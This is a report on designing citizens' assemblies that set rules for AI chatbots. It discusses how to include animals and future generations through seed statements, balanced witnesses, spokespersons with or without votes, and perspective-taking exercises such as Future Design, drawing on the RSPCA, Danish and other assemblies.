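An organiser could use the following six seed statements in an exercise on chatbot rules if its remit includes the question of whose interests the chatbot should consider. Three favour considering animals or future people, and three favour limiting that consideration.

1. "The AI should tell users when its advice could cause animals to suffer." This refers to animals themselves, so nobody can mistake support for it for concern about the environment. It also describes something the chatbot would do, which makes it easier to turn into a rule.
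2. "The AI should not bring up animal welfare unless the user asks about it." This is the direct opposite of the first seed. It lets people who dislike unrequested moral advice say so without having to claim that animals do not matter.
3. "The AI should put people's needs before animals' needs when they conflict." Many people probably believe this, and leaving it out would make the set look biased. Someone can agree with it and still want the chatbot to warn users about suffering that would be easy to avoid.
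4. "The AI should consider how its advice could affect people who are not born yet." This introduces future people without saying how much they should count. "Not born yet" also excludes today's children, whom participants might include in "future generations".
5. "The AI should leave it to governments to look after future generations." Someone may care a great deal about future people but think that a chatbot is the wrong place to protect them. This seed gives them a reasonable position to support.
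6. "The AI should care as much about people born in 100 years as about people alive today." This is more demanding than the fourth seed. The difference in support between the two would suggest how many people are willing to consider future people but not to treat them as equals.

All six seeds use everyday words, and each expresses one main idea. The organiser should still test them on a few dozen people and rewrite any that many people pass on. For example, if people pass on the fifth seed because they do not trust governments, "The AI should not try to protect future generations" would be clearer, though blunter.

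If large majorities agree with both of the first two seeds, some participants are probably misreading the statements or agreeing out of habit (acquiescence). Few people will see both seeds in a large Polis conversation, so the organiser would have to compare the overall results or put both to everyone in a survey afterwards.

The third and sixth seeds rank one group's interests against another's or treat them as equal. Similar statements in Collective Constitutional AI divided the two opinion groups and did not enter the constitution, so these seeds may not produce rules either. They still help show where agreement ends. Without them, an organiser might assume that people who support a mild warning about animal suffering also support treating animals as equals.

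Six seeds on these subjects could be too many for a general exercise. Added to the 21 in Collective Constitutional AI, they would make up 22 per cent of the set, and participants might conclude that the organiser was especially interested in animals and future people. The organiser could use only the first, second, fourth and fifth seeds, and write similar opposed pairs about other people whom a chatbot's advice affects, such as the user's children or workers in other countries.

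Any of these seed statements would remind participants of animals or future people, so if an organiser wants to know how many participants would mention them unprompted, the organiser has to ask an open question first, such as "Who or what should the AI consider when it gives advice?"

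## Choosing briefing materials and witnesses

An open question or a balanced set of seed statements can put animals and future generations on the agenda, but participants may still know little about either. In a citizens' assembly, they learn mostly from briefing papers and witnesses. If information accounts for most changes of opinion about animals, as Garner found, the people who choose the information strongly influence the result.

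### How evidence reaches participants

The organiser usually puts someone in charge of deciding what participants need to know. That person drafts a briefing paper, often with help from specialists, and picks witnesses to give short talks and answer questions. Ideally, other people check the plan for errors and missing viewpoints before participants see any of it.

The National Assembly for Wales hired one organisation to recruit members for its citizens' assembly and another, Involve, to run everything else. Together they chose an "expert lead", the politics professor Graham Smith, who worked with the speakers to prepare the content. A single lead can make the talks fit together, but anything the lead overlooks will probably be left out unless a speaker notices.

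The RSPCA, the British animal charity, had a nine-member advisory group for its assembly on animal welfare. According to Participedia, its members knew about farming, welfare science, law, food and deliberation, and they helped choose the topics. A group like this can catch more omissions than one person, provided some of its members disagree with the organiser.

An expert gives participants the facts, while an advocate argues for a conclusion. If the topic is henhouses, an expert might explain how hens behave when they have more space and point out where scientists disagree, while an advocate might argue that governments should ban cages. One person can do both, since someone who has studied hens for twenty years probably has an opinion about cages. The organiser should ask such a witness to separate findings from opinions, and tell participants which role each witness has.

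Confusion about roles can be unfair to witnesses as well as participants. *Experts and evidence* (2020), which examines mini-publics on energy and the environment, identifies fairness problems for both groups and for organisers. For example, jurors may treat a scientist who agreed to explain turbine noise as a campaigner for wind farms.

Accurate facts can also be persuasive. RSPCA's *Animal Futures* quotes an assembly member who said that the "over a billion chickens" people rear and slaughter every year "really stuck with me". A figure on how many poor families rely on cheap chicken might have stuck just as well. Someone checking a briefing therefore has to ask both whether its facts are true and which facts a critic would add.

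### The RSPCA's assembly

The RSPCA already had a position on the future of animal welfare when it commissioned and paid for the 2025 Citizens' Assembly on the Future of Animal Welfare. In 2024 it commissioned the Wilberforce Report, in which the consultancy Firetail described five possible futures for animals in 2050. The charity responded to the report by calling for a new "social contract" in which people would treat animals as sentient beings rather than as commodities.

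The assembly's agenda came partly from the public. In an online exercise called The Big Conversation, people contributed about 250 ideas for improving animals' lives. The organisers tested the ideas in a nationally representative poll, and the most popular ones shaped the programme. The poll gave people with no interest in the charity some say, but they could only choose among ideas that others had sent in.

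The organisers then posted 15,600 letters to households in England and Wales, a fifth of them in the most deprived areas. They had expected about 1 per cent of households to respond, but fewer did, so the Sortition Foundation, which ran the lottery, emailed people on its database who had already taken part in such exercises or shown an interest in them. In all, 336 people registered.

The lottery balanced age, gender, region, education and attitudes towards animals. Balancing attitudes was sensible, because an assembly on animal welfare might otherwise have too many animal lovers. But the lottery could only draw from people who had registered, and those with no interest in animals may have ignored the letter. After some withdrawals and replacements, 44 people took part. Each received £300, plus up to £30 for extra online work.

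Members met six times between May and July, for about 25 hours in total. They heard 18 speakers on pets, wildlife, current farming, new farm technology, and the moral and legal status of animals. They also learned about the Wilberforce Report and answered polls on how much each subject needed to change. New Citizen Project, the consultancy that designed and ran the process, invited outside stakeholders to comment on whether the draft recommendations were realistic.

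Fifteen recommendations reached the required 75 per cent support, and most reportedly got more than 90 per cent. Members wanted to ban all cages for livestock, phase out intensive farming by 2035, ban shooting animals for sport and teach animal welfare in schools.

Members did some exercises in imagining an animal's perspective, but animals had no formal representative, such as a proxy or guardian. According to Participedia, the evaluation covered whether members felt heard, informed and respected, but not how well the process had represented animals' interests. Members could therefore all have been satisfied even if they had misunderstood the interests of hens.

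### What the charity did with the recommendations

The RSPCA had kept the right to decide which recommendations to adopt. In its formal response, it supported most of them but rejected shared school pets, because classrooms can be noisy and stressful for animals. It preferred stronger local authorities to the separate pet regulator that members had proposed. It also thought farming would need until after 2035 to change.

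Members had also asked for a cap on supermarkets' profit margins on higher-welfare meat. The charity replied that an "enforced price cap" was not the most effective solution. But a cap on margins is different from a cap on prices, so the reply did not quite address the proposal.

A sixteenth proposal, on using technology to monitor farm animals, received 73 per cent of the vote. If all 44 members voted, 32 were in favour, and it would have passed with one more vote. The RSPCA printed it alongside the successful recommendations, clearly noted that it had missed the threshold, and added its own demands about AI.

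The charity's demands went beyond the proposal that members voted on. Members wanted to help farmers adopt monitoring technology and to reassure them that it was not a way to police them. The charity asked for rules to ensure that people use AI only to improve animal welfare, and for the government's AI Safety Institute to assess how AI affects animals. Both may be good ideas, but a charity that cites the assembly when lobbying for them should say that neither was in the members' proposal.

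### Did the funder get the answers it wanted?

Several recommendations matched campaigns that the RSPCA was already running, including its campaigns against cages and for labels showing how farmers raised the animals. This is weak evidence that the charity's funding had secured support for its own programme, because the same match would appear if its goals were simply popular. Members also wanted to end intensive farming sooner than the charity thought realistic, which would be surprising if they had merely adopted its views.

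Still, a funder can influence the general direction of an assembly without controlling every detail. An outsider can't judge from the number of speakers alone whether this assembly heard a fair case. They would also need to know how much time witnesses who opposed the charity's aims were given, and how well those witnesses argued. The chosen themes also left out animal experiments, where protecting animals might mean delaying a treatment for people.

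The RSPCA overstated the assembly's result in public. In *Citizens' assembly urges UK government to act on animal welfare pledges* (2025), the charity's assistant policy director says that "animal welfare is a top priority for people across the UK". But the assembly had 44 members from England and Wales, and their task was to improve animal welfare, not to rank it against housing or health.

A Danish panel on pig farming is a useful comparison because the state commissioned it. Mehr Demokratie, a German organisation that campaigns for public participation, reports in its article *Fewer pigs, more space* that 31 citizens met regularly in early 2026, for about 32 hours in total. They heard from scientists, pig farmers and animal welfare groups. EPTA, a European network with a database of projects on technology and policy, notes in its entry *Citizen's panel on animal welfare* that an independent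 secretariat managed the panel.

The Danish panel was at least as demanding as the British assembly. Its members called for fewer pigs, an end to live pig exports, and at least 1.3 square metres indoors and 2.4 outdoors for each animal. Their 33 measures received 97 per cent support on average, and although members could publish minority opinions, none did. A group can evidently reach strong conclusions about farm animals without a campaigning funder.

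But other influences may have affected the Danish panel. Sentient Media, a news outlet that covers farming and animals, reports that undercover investigations exposed conditions on Danish pig farms in 2025. In January 2026, the month the panel started, a citizens' initiative on animal welfare collected 50,000 signatures in 72 hours. Some panel members may have arrived with firm opinions.

Three academics who accompanied the panel thought that its information was balanced. But Lars Aagaard, who chairs the parliamentary committee that received the recommendations, said he would have liked an assessment of their economic consequences. The organisers recommended a broader range of information next time. According to the Danish industry association, pig production supports 33,300 jobs, so an economist would have been an obvious witness. The members might still have made the same recommendations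 after hearing from one, but politicians would have had less reason to dismiss them.

People discussing farming may think of animals without an animal charity's prompting, but people discussing chatbots may not. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' forums, and attitudes to agriculture, environment and rural priorities* reports that participants in two forums spontaneously named animal welfare as a principle for future farm policy.

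### Testing the effect of witnesses

An experiment in Finland tested whether the order of witnesses affects what participants conclude. In March 2021, 70 residents spent a weekend discussing covid restrictions online, in two groups of 35. One group questioned a law professor and a sociologist on the first day and two health experts on the second. The other group questioned the same four people in the opposite order.

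After the first day, the group that had heard only the health experts had clearly shifted towards favouring binding restrictions over recommendations. The next day, after hearing about law and social harms, it moved back. The researchers found no systematic difference between the two groups' opinions at the end, either on this question or in a combined score for five restrictions.

The order of witnesses may therefore matter little if participants eventually hear all of them. With 35 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants had also lived with the pandemic for a year and could compare the witnesses' claims with their own experience. Few people have experience of fish farming to compare with witnesses' claims, and nobody has experience of life in 2150.

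The experiment did not test what happens when a viewpoint is missing, because everyone heard both pairs. But the shift after the first day tentatively suggests that leaving one out could change the result. If the weekend had ended there, the researchers would have recorded more support for binding restrictions in that group. The British workshops on animal research showed a similar reversal.

The witnesses also influenced which questions participants asked. Participants asked the health experts about vaccines and new variants, and asked the other pair about emergency powers and most of the side effects of restrictions. This was partly because the organisers had told participants to keep to each expert's field. Similarly, if all the witnesses in an assembly on chatbots were software engineers, a participant with a question about hens might have nobody to ask.

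### Neutral experts or paired advocates

Neutral experts are better for questions of fact, such as whether fish feel pain or how long nuclear waste stays dangerous. If an organiser pairs a scientist who presents well-established findings with someone who denies them, participants may conclude that the evidence is evenly divided. Where scientists do disagree, one expert can describe the disagreement, or two can each explain their interpretation.

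Scientific expertise cannot settle how much a hen's suffering should count against the price of eggs. If a panel includes only experts, participants may mistake a scientist's values for scientific findings. Paired advocates make the disagreement clear by arguing for different answers to the same question, each with the same amount of time. Participants can ask both advocates about the weak points in their cases.

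Pairing opposing advocates has its own problems. One advocate may be a better speaker, and an organiser could deliberately choose a weak opponent. Letting each side nominate its speaker reduces that risk. A debate between two people can also suggest only two possible answers. Participants may then settle halfway between them, even if one advocate has taken an extreme position to pull the compromise in that direction.

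For a subject like animals or future generations, it is usually best to hear first from an expert on the facts, then from two advocates on what to do. Both advocates should see the briefing paper in advance and be able to propose corrections. Participants should also be able to call another witness if they notice a gap, as members of the Irish biodiversity assembly in effect did.

### Four additions to an AI exercise

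The cheapest addition is a single page on how chatbots' answers can affect animals. Part of it might read:

A farmer may ask a chatbot how many hens will fit in a barn. Mentioning the hens' welfare could prevent suffering, but it could also annoy a farmer who did not ask about it, or lead to higher costs. People disagree about whether the chatbot should mention welfare anyway or only if the farmer asks.

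Participants could read the page in about five minutes, and it would give everyone the same starting point. The page could fail if its examples all involve cruelty that nobody would defend, or if participants read it and forget it. The organiser could measure its effect by giving it to a random half of the small groups first and comparing the rules that the two halves draft. The other groups should then receive it before the final vote.

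A welfare scientist could explain what hens, pigs or fish need and how researchers find out. A ten-minute talk and twenty minutes of questions would correct participants' mistakes about animals, which the animals cannot do themselves. But a specialist on hens may know little about octopuses, and participants may treat the scientist's opinion about chatbots as expert knowledge. Someone who understands language models should also be available, because the scientist cannot tell participants whether a chatbot could follow the rule they propose.

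An advocate for animals and an opponent would together need about 45 minutes, including questions. The advocate speaks as a human on behalf of animals, whereas a spokesperson speaks as the animal. Hearing both sides would help participants see how a rule might burden users and farmers. The opponent needs to disagree with the proposed rule for chatbots, perhaps because they think human needs should come first or that a chatbot should answer only the question it receives. A farmer may be a poor choice, since they might use the time to defend a particular farm, or might even welcome advice on keeping hens healthy.

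For future generations, the organiser could invite a forecaster for half an hour to describe the possible long-term effects of a chatbot's advice. If a ministry asks a chatbot where to store nuclear waste, for example, participants could consider what happens if people forget where it is. Nobody in the room will be able to check a prediction about 2150, as they could one about next year, so the forecaster should avoid false precision by giving ranges, explaining their assumptions and saying where they are guessing.

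Scenarios can be as one-sided as any other briefing. One of the futures in the Wilberforce Report is a "tech-centric" world in which people treat animals as mere resources. Someone who hears only this scenario may judge farm technology more harshly than someone who also hears about sensors that detect sick hens early. A forecaster should include at least one future in which the proposed rule proves unnecessary or harmful.

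All four additions would take just under two hours. That is about 7 per cent of a 25-hour assembly but nearly half of a four-hour session, which would leave too little time for privacy, accuracy and the other people whom chatbots affect. In a short session, the organiser could use only the page, with an added paragraph about future people, and have a welfare scientist and a forecaster on call to answer written questions.

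## Giving animals, nature or future people a seat or a spokesperson

An advocate who speaks at a briefing usually leaves before members draft any rules, so an organiser who wants animals, nature or future people to have more influence can give them a spokesperson inside the assembly. Artists, researchers and a few officials have tried this for cows, a river, a sea and the organisms in a Berlin green space, mostly in staged events with no power over policy.

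### From a visitor to a veto

A visitor who speaks once has no vote and the least power. They can tell members about hens on the first morning, but members may draft the rule on farming advice weeks later, when nobody is there to notice that it leaves hens out.

A spokesperson who stays throughout the deliberation can ask about hens whenever a draft affects them, and members have to reply to someone whose job is to object. This can change the wording of a proposal long before the vote. If the spokesperson has no vote, the final count reflects only the citizens' views.

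A reserved seat with a vote also gives the spokesperson bargaining power, because members have a reason to amend a proposal to win that vote when the result looks close. But the result no longer measures only the citizens' opinion, because the organiser has added votes to theirs.

A spokesperson with a veto can stop a proposal that everyone else supports, so members have to negotiate with them over every proposal. A power of delay is milder because the spokesperson can only send a proposal back for another discussion, after which members can pass it anyway. A short assembly may not have time for that second discussion.

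### Cows and children in Gelderland

De-Mooo-cracy was a mock citizens' assembly on how cows and humans could live together justly and sustainably in the Dutch province of Gelderland in 2050. It took place before an audience at a conference in Nijmegen on 24 October 2023. According to Participedia's *De-Mooo-cracy! A performative experiment with a cow-human citizen's assembly*, the artist and researcher Anne van Veen recruited people with experience of amateur theatre or storytelling, and six completed the project. Four spoke for cows alive today and two for human children of the future. Cows got more seats because policies on cows affect more cows than people.

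The six prepared in four sessions. Each invented a biography for one cow or child and wore a badge with its picture. They learned about dairy and meat production and the landscape of the Achterhoek, a dairy-farming region. They also visited a farm, where they spent some time with the cows without the farmer. In a pretend talk show, a facilitator interviewed the "cows" about the bodies they would like to have. In the last session, the group turned its vision into policy measures.

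A measure needed 80 per cent consent, or five of the six spokespersons, so the cows' spokespersons could not pass anything without at least one of the two children's spokespersons. Almost every measure passed unanimously. The group voted to phase out cow breeding within 15 years and compensate farmers, to stop treating cows as property, and to ban killing them except for euthanasia. It also wanted governments to recognise animals' resistance as a form of voting.

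The participants probably agreed so easily because they had similar views from the start. All six cared about animal welfare or animal rights, and all but one were vegetarian or vegan. A seventh participant, a butcher, left after the first session because the content conflicted with their values and professional interests. Van Veen had also planned spokespersons for present-day humans and future cows but dropped both when so few people joined, so nobody spoke for the farmers whose herds the assembly voted to phase out or for the cows that would be alive in 2050.

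The organisers interviewed all six participants afterwards to evaluate the project. Several said that the farm visit had affected them emotionally, and some said they thought more about cows as individuals or about their own diet. They also doubted whether anyone could represent a cow's perspective accurately. These interviews suggest that biographies and a farm visit can help sympathetic people take the role seriously, but not that they would persuade people who are unsympathetic. Participedia found no sign that anyone had formally submitted the recommendations to a government.

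### A river, a sea and a garden

Many of these events borrow from the Council of All Beings, an exercise by the environmental activist Joanna Macy in which people speak as other living things, often wearing masks they have made. The exercise is meant to change how participants feel about nature, so they do not vote or make recommendations. Phoebe Tickell, founder of the organisation Moral Imaginations, worked with Macy to adapt it into the "interspecies council", which is meant to inform real decisions.

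In April 2023, Policy Lab, a design team in the UK civil service, brought 24 people together beside the River Roding in Barking to speak for species living in and around the river. Some had a professional or community interest in the area. Policy Lab's *Using experimental methods to reimagine decision-making for the freshwater system, post 2043* (2024) describes the session, in which participants considered, for example, what might concern a bee or a reed warbler. The discussion brought out conflicts between species and prompted the group to think about compromises.

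Policy Lab says the ideas may or may not influence how officials make decisions about water. Within a week, almost all participants reported a noticeable, lasting change in how they saw or felt about nature, the world or themselves. That is too soon to know whether a change will last, and their feelings do not show whether the river's wildlife benefited.

The Embassy of the North Sea, a Dutch collective that includes lawyers, designers and anthropologists, starts from the idea that the sea owns itself. In September 2022 it staged a prosecution of the Dutch government for neglecting the sea, with judges, lawyers and the voices of non-humans, according to *More-than-human governance experiments in Europe* (Chwalisz and Reid, 2024). In a trial, someone has to answer an accusation, which a council of animals on its own does not require. But this trial was theatre, and its judges could not order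 the government to do anything.

The artists' group Club Real has let spokespersons for other organisms make decisions about real land. In Vienna, it counted 450 kinds of organism on the site of a former greenhouse, drew 15 by lot and gave each a human representative in a "garden parliament". According to the Impulse Theater Festival, the stinging nettles' representative proposed that nettles take over the whole area, while the rye's representative wanted to trim back shrubs and weeds. A similar parliament in Berlin has met once or twice a year since 2019. It draws 15 species by lot from more than 400, according to Ballhaus Ost's *Organismendemokratie*.

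After six months, Club Real decided that the Vienna parliament needed a court. brut Wien's *Lose Nature* advertised an event in which audience members judged whether the parliament's laws were consistent with the garden's constitution and its declaration of organisms' rights. The Berlin version also lets people bring complaints on behalf of species without a seat in the parliament (Berliner Ratschlag für Demokratie, 2024). Such a court is the closest any of these projects came to a veto. It has an advantage over a spokesperson's veto because judges have to cite a written rule when they reject a law.

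### Using animals' behaviour as evidence

Animals in the Room, an international group of philosophers, scientists and animal welfare specialists, wants to base representation on what animals do. One member, the welfare scientist Becca Franks, watched koi carp for many hours and learned that the flow of the water is extremely important to them. Few people would guess this by imagining themselves as a fish, and someone speaking for koi might ask for cleaner water or fewer herons instead.

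Melanie Challenger's *Animals in the Room* describes a proposal from a group she helped found to use video, sound recordings and observations of behaviour as animals' testimony when they cannot be in the room. Someone with the right knowledge and no conflict of interest would interpret it, much as others do for people who cannot communicate because of age or disability. Challenger, a vice-president of the RSPCA, says that the group has started working with partners on trials, but that nobody yet knows whether the approach will make a difference. Positive News' *Giving non-human beings a seat at the table* adds that one major project concerns conflicts between bears and people in Europe.

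This approach would suit an assembly on chatbots fairly well. A film could show how hens behave in barns with more or less space, and members could ask the interpreter what the film leaves out. But the film could not show whether a chatbot should raise the subject with a farmer who asked only about costs. The method also does not work for future people, since nobody can observe them. A spokesperson for people living in 2150 has to choose among possible futures, so an organiser could ask two spokespersons to start from different ones.

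Some philosophers want animals to take part directly. In *Citizens' Assemblies, But With Animals & Plants*, an interview with Sentientism, Eva Meijer suggests that some animals, such as those in cities, could participate through their behaviour and their encounters with people, while humans represent other animals, plants and future generations. Sue Donaldson and Janneke Vink disagree about direct participation in *Realizing Interspecies Democracy* (Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon, 2021). Vink thinks that animals cannot deliberately try to influence political institutions, so democracies should govern with animals' interests in mind. Donaldson replies that rulers used similar claims about ability to exclude women, the poor and colonised peoples.

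Donaldson's warning is a good reason to look for evidence of what animals want before deciding for them. But an AI assembly would still need a spokesperson for animals, because even if a hen can show which barn she prefers, someone else has to explain what her preference implies for a chatbot.

### Who chooses the spokesperson and who checks them

An animal cannot replace a spokesperson who misrepresents it, the way voters can replace a politician. The political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed in the 1990s that environmental campaigners should act as a special electorate, choosing legislators to represent future generations. These campaigners would probably know and care about the subject, but the scheme would give one political movement extra seats. Robyn Eckersley, another political theorist, argues that everyone affected by a decision should be included in deliberation about it, and suggests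 human proxies for those who cannot speak.

von Essen and Allen (2017), in *Solidarity Between Human and Non-Human Animals*, suggest that citizens should check the spokespersons. The Aarhus Convention, an international agreement on public participation in environmental decisions, lets non-governmental organisations speak on behalf of nature. Von Essen and Allen worry that these organisations could make almost any claim about what animals need, because the animals cannot contradict them. They propose that an organisation claiming to speak for animals could convene a mini-public, whose randomly selected members would question its claims and reach a verdict.

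Suppose a charity says that hens need perches. The jury could ask how researchers know this, whether all breeds use them and what the perches would cost. The charity would have to provide evidence, which is better than the jury taking its word. But the jurors are also human and could share the charity's mistakes, as von Essen and Allen acknowledge.

Many people seem willing to accept a spokesperson who can speak but not vote. In *Who Speaks for Deer?*, Vrla (2019) asked US adults to imagine belonging to a group deciding whether to build an industrial complex in a forest. The group already included an ecology professor, a hiker and representatives of business, workers and homeowners. Participants rated their support for adding someone to speak for the forest, its animals or its plants, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

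Vrla analysed 591 responses. Average support for a spokesperson was 5.2 for the animals, 5.1 for the forest and 4.7 for the plants, where 5 meant "somewhat support". Some opponents thought that adding people would confuse or slow the discussion, and one participant wrote, "I think we need people to speak for us." The spokesperson was hypothetical and could speak but not vote. Support might fall if the spokesperson's vote could defeat the participants' own choice.

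### What goes wrong, and what organisers have tried

A spokesperson may use an animal to express their own politics. In April 2025, the British campaign group Foodrise held an interspecies council on the government's plans for land use in England, where 35 people spoke for beings such as a pig, an oak, an earthworm and moss. Foodrise's director had already been dismayed that the plans treated land mainly as something for humans to use. Foodrise's *More Than Human* (2025) reports that the people speaking for these beings called for a move from owning land to taking responsibility for it, and from seeing land as a resource to seeing it as a relationship.

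The campaign group Foodrise told readers that its formal response to the government was "drawn entirely from the voices of the species". An earthworm needs moist soil and food, but it has no opinion about land ownership, so officials who take this description literally could mistake the group's views for evidence about worms.

De-Mooo-cracy offers a partial remedy. Its participants spoke as cows or children in one part of the room and deliberated as assembly members in another, so the audience could tell which role they were in. An organiser could also require spokespersons to link each demand to one of the animal's needs and give evidence for that need, or ask two people with opposing views on farming to speak for the same hen. Whatever they both ask for is more likely to come from what they learned about hens than from their politics.

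Popular animals can also displace less popular ones. In Vrla's survey, people who first saw a photograph of deer were about 0.4 points more supportive of a spokesperson for the forest's animals. (One table in the dissertation shows the opposite, apparently because its labels are swapped.) Photographs of a forest and a shrub had no clear effect. If members could choose which animals to represent, they might well pick deer or dolphins over farmed fish.

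Club Real deals with this by choosing species by lot. For a version in Frankfurt, WDC 2026's *Vortrag* describes a draw from seven groups of organisms, with recently introduced species added. This gives both snails and bacteria a fair chance, so an organiser who is mainly concerned about suffering could limit the draw to animals that may be able to suffer, and give more chances to those affected in the largest numbers. Hens and farmed fish would then be likely choices when the rules concern a chatbot that advises farmers.

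Some participants find the exercise silly or irrelevant. *What if a citizens' assembly were to design a future Cyprus peace process?* (Perry-Kessaris, Mullen and Onurkan Samani, 2025) describes a short interspecies council with 20 people who had been involved in the island's peace process. The organisers randomly assigned each person a species, such as a lionfish, a cicada or an olive tree, and provided a picture and some basic facts. Several participants enjoyed it and thought it encouraged empathy. But one group thought it might inspire only a few people, and another suggested representing a different human community instead.

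The participants in Cyprus wanted more time and a clearer link between the imaginative exercise and the political question. One group became so attached to the species it represented that it had little time left to empathise with others, and it suggested having each person represent several species in turn. Organisers can also let participants talk about an animal instead of speaking as one. "A hen in this barn could not spread her wings" makes the same point as "I cannot spread my wings", and a shy or sceptical participant is more likely to say it.

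People outside the assembly can also raise this objection. Chwalisz and Reid quote Eva Rovers, who works on Dutch citizens' assemblies, as saying that people who feel unheard will understandably wonder why others are making such an effort to give trees a say. An assembly on AI rules would invite the same complaint if it reserved a seat for hens but had no one from a poor farming area.

A spokesperson for "nature" faces a different problem when the interests of individual animals and ecosystems conflict, as when deer damage a young forest. Challenger gives the example of an adder her family used to see basking near their home. After the forestry authority regraded the road, they never saw it there again. British law protects adders, but Challenger says this mostly means keeping the local population from dying out, which would not necessarily save the places that matter to one adder.

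Separate seats make such conflicts visible. In the Vienna garden, nettles and rye had different representatives, so neither representative could claim to speak for nature as a whole. Each still spoke for an entire species, while De-Mooo-cracy's participants spoke for individual cows. An assembly could use both forms by giving one seat to the animals a rule would affect and another to their ecosystem.

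### Four reserved votes in an assembly of 50

Suppose an assembly on AI rules has 50 voting members: 46 citizens and four spokespersons, one each for farmed animals, wild animals, ecosystems and future people. They vote on whether a chatbot should mention animal welfare when a farmer asks how many hens will fit in a barn. If everyone votes, the proposal needs 26 votes to pass by a simple majority and 38 with a 75 per cent threshold. The table shows how many of those votes must come from citizens.

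| How the four spokespersons vote | Citizens needed, simple majority | Citizens needed, 75 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|
| No spokespersons, only the 46 citizens vote | 24 | 35 |
| All four in favour | 22 | 34 |
| Three in favour, one against | 23 | 35 |
| All four against | 26 | 38 |

Under a simple majority, the spokespersons can change the result only if between 22 and 25 citizens support the rule. Their four votes can pass a rule that would otherwise fail with 22 or 23 citizens in favour, or defeat one that would otherwise pass with 24 or 25.

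Under the 75 per cent rule, the four spokespersons can save a proposal from failing only if exactly 34 citizens support it, but they can defeat one that has the support of 35, 36 or 37. Reserved votes are therefore more useful for blocking a harmful rule, such as a ban on the chatbot mentioning animal welfare, than for winning a new protection. The spokespersons also help to pass a rule only if all four agree. If the spokesperson for ecosystems objects that roomier barns take up more land, the rule needs 35 citizens, the same as if there were no spokespersons.

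Real assemblies use this threshold. EP Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens assembly* reports that the 175-member assembly included a statement in its recommendations if at least 75 per cent of votes were in favour. The RSPCA's assembly narrowly defeated a proposal on monitoring farm animals. Four more seats, all voting in favour, would have carried it with exactly 75 per cent (36 of 48). Three would not have been enough, because adding seats also raises the number of votes needed.

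A result that depends on votes reserved for spokespersons is easy to attack, because the organiser chose how many votes to reserve and who would cast them. Chwalisz and Reid think that speaking for nature can help people see an issue from other perspectives, but question whether a decision can rest on it alone. An organiser who still wants reserved votes should publish them separately from the citizens' votes, so that readers can see whether the citizens alone would have reached the same result.

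For most citizens' assemblies on AI, a better choice is a spokesperson who attends throughout, has no vote and can send each draft back once. If a draft rule no longer covered hens, the spokesperson could point this out and make members discuss it again. If members still left hens out, the record would show that they had considered them.

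## Perspective-taking exercises and the veil of ignorance

When a spokesperson argues for hens or future people, everyone else still speaks as themselves. An organiser can instead ask all the participants to set aside their own point of view for part of a session. In a perspective-taking exercise, each person imagines being someone in particular, such as a resident of their town in 2060, which encourages them to take that person's side. Behind a veil of ignorance, people choose a rule without knowing who they will be when it applies. This should stop them from favouring anyone, including themselves.

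### One imagined future person in a group of three

Much of the research on speaking for future people comes from Future Design, a method that the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo thought of in March 2012. In his account for the Future Design Research Center, Saijo was at dinner after giving a seminar in Massachusetts on social dilemmas, in which people who each pursue their own interest end up worse off together. Someone pointed out that his solution left out future people, and Saijo suggested that someone could play an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate with the present one. Another guest told him that the Iroquois already considered important decisions from seven generations ahead.

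Kamijo and colleagues, including Saijo, tested the idea in 2014 with students at Kochi University of Technology. Each "generation" of three students had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money to divide among themselves. The first generation could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Whenever a generation took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next one. Four generations that all took the larger sum would receive 9,000 yen in total, while four that all took the smaller one would receive 10,800. But taking the smaller sum always left a generation with less money, because later groups could not give anything back.

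Kuo, Wu and colleagues studied groups of three students in *The impact of imaginary future generations* (2026). In some groups, one student drew a card instructing them to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. Of these groups, 60 per cent (21 of 35) chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent (7 of 25) of the groups without such a student.

By the end of the discussion, about 54 per cent of the other students in the card holders' groups also favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of students in ordinary groups. The role made the most difference in groups where at least one member had seemed less generous on a separate test. Groups of three generous students chose the sustainable option about half the time with or without the role. This is encouraging for an organiser, because people who would consider the future anyway don't need the exercise.

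The experiment was small, though. Its 60 decisions came from only 12 chains of groups, and each group could see earlier groups' choices on a whiteboard, so the decisions were not independent. The researchers also worried that Japanese students might have felt obliged to do what their professors seemed to want. One member of a group of three has far more influence than one member of an assembly of 50. The future people in this game were other students in a waiting room, who would collect their money later the same day.

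Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, tested perspective-taking with individuals instead of groups. Each participant first imagined belonging to the next generation and said what they would ask of the previous one, then returned to their own generation and decided alone. Kuo and colleagues report that these participants were 15.8 per cent more likely to choose the sustainable option than people who played the ordinary game. An online exercise with no discussion could use the same method.

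### Yahaba in 2060

Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, used Future Design in 2015 to plan its revitalisation. Residents discussed the plan in groups, some speaking for the current generation and others for people living in the town in 2060. The University of Osaka, which worked with the town, describes this as the first practical use of the method. The university now lists at least 18 such projects, including one on health and climate in Hamburg.

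*The Story of Mikiko in Yahaba Town* follows a resident who spoke for a future generation. The group representing the current generation wanted free medical care and education for children. Mikiko thought they were preoccupied with immediate problems and told them that their actions would determine the world her generation lived in. She did not blame them, because in their place she would have focused on the same problems.

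The people Mikiko argued with were already thinking of children, many of whom could still be living in Yahaba in 2060. Her role added the question of what sort of town those children would have once they were middle-aged and others had been born after them. When participants talk warmly about children, an organiser could raise the same question by asking them to name a year.

Participants eventually have to vote as themselves, so it matters whether playing a role still affects their views afterward. In *Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making*, Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues (2019) studied a later exercise in the town and found that people who had played the future role went on to hold both the present and future viewpoints at once. An assembly would want this result, since members who considered only the interests of people in 2060 would be no more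 impartial than members who considered only those of people today. In *Praxis of Future Design*, a manual for running these sessions, Nakagawa (2024) describes the aim as making people today willing to represent future generations.

### Later tests, including the failures

Kuo and colleagues tested a version short enough for a survey. In late 2021, they asked 950 people in Taiwan to compare four carbon tax schemes with a fifth option, no carbon tax. About half, chosen at random, first imagined taking a time machine to 2050 and wrote about the scenery, the air and people's lives there. The researchers then told them to travel back as representatives of future generations. Depending on the scheme, these respondents were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to prefer the tax.

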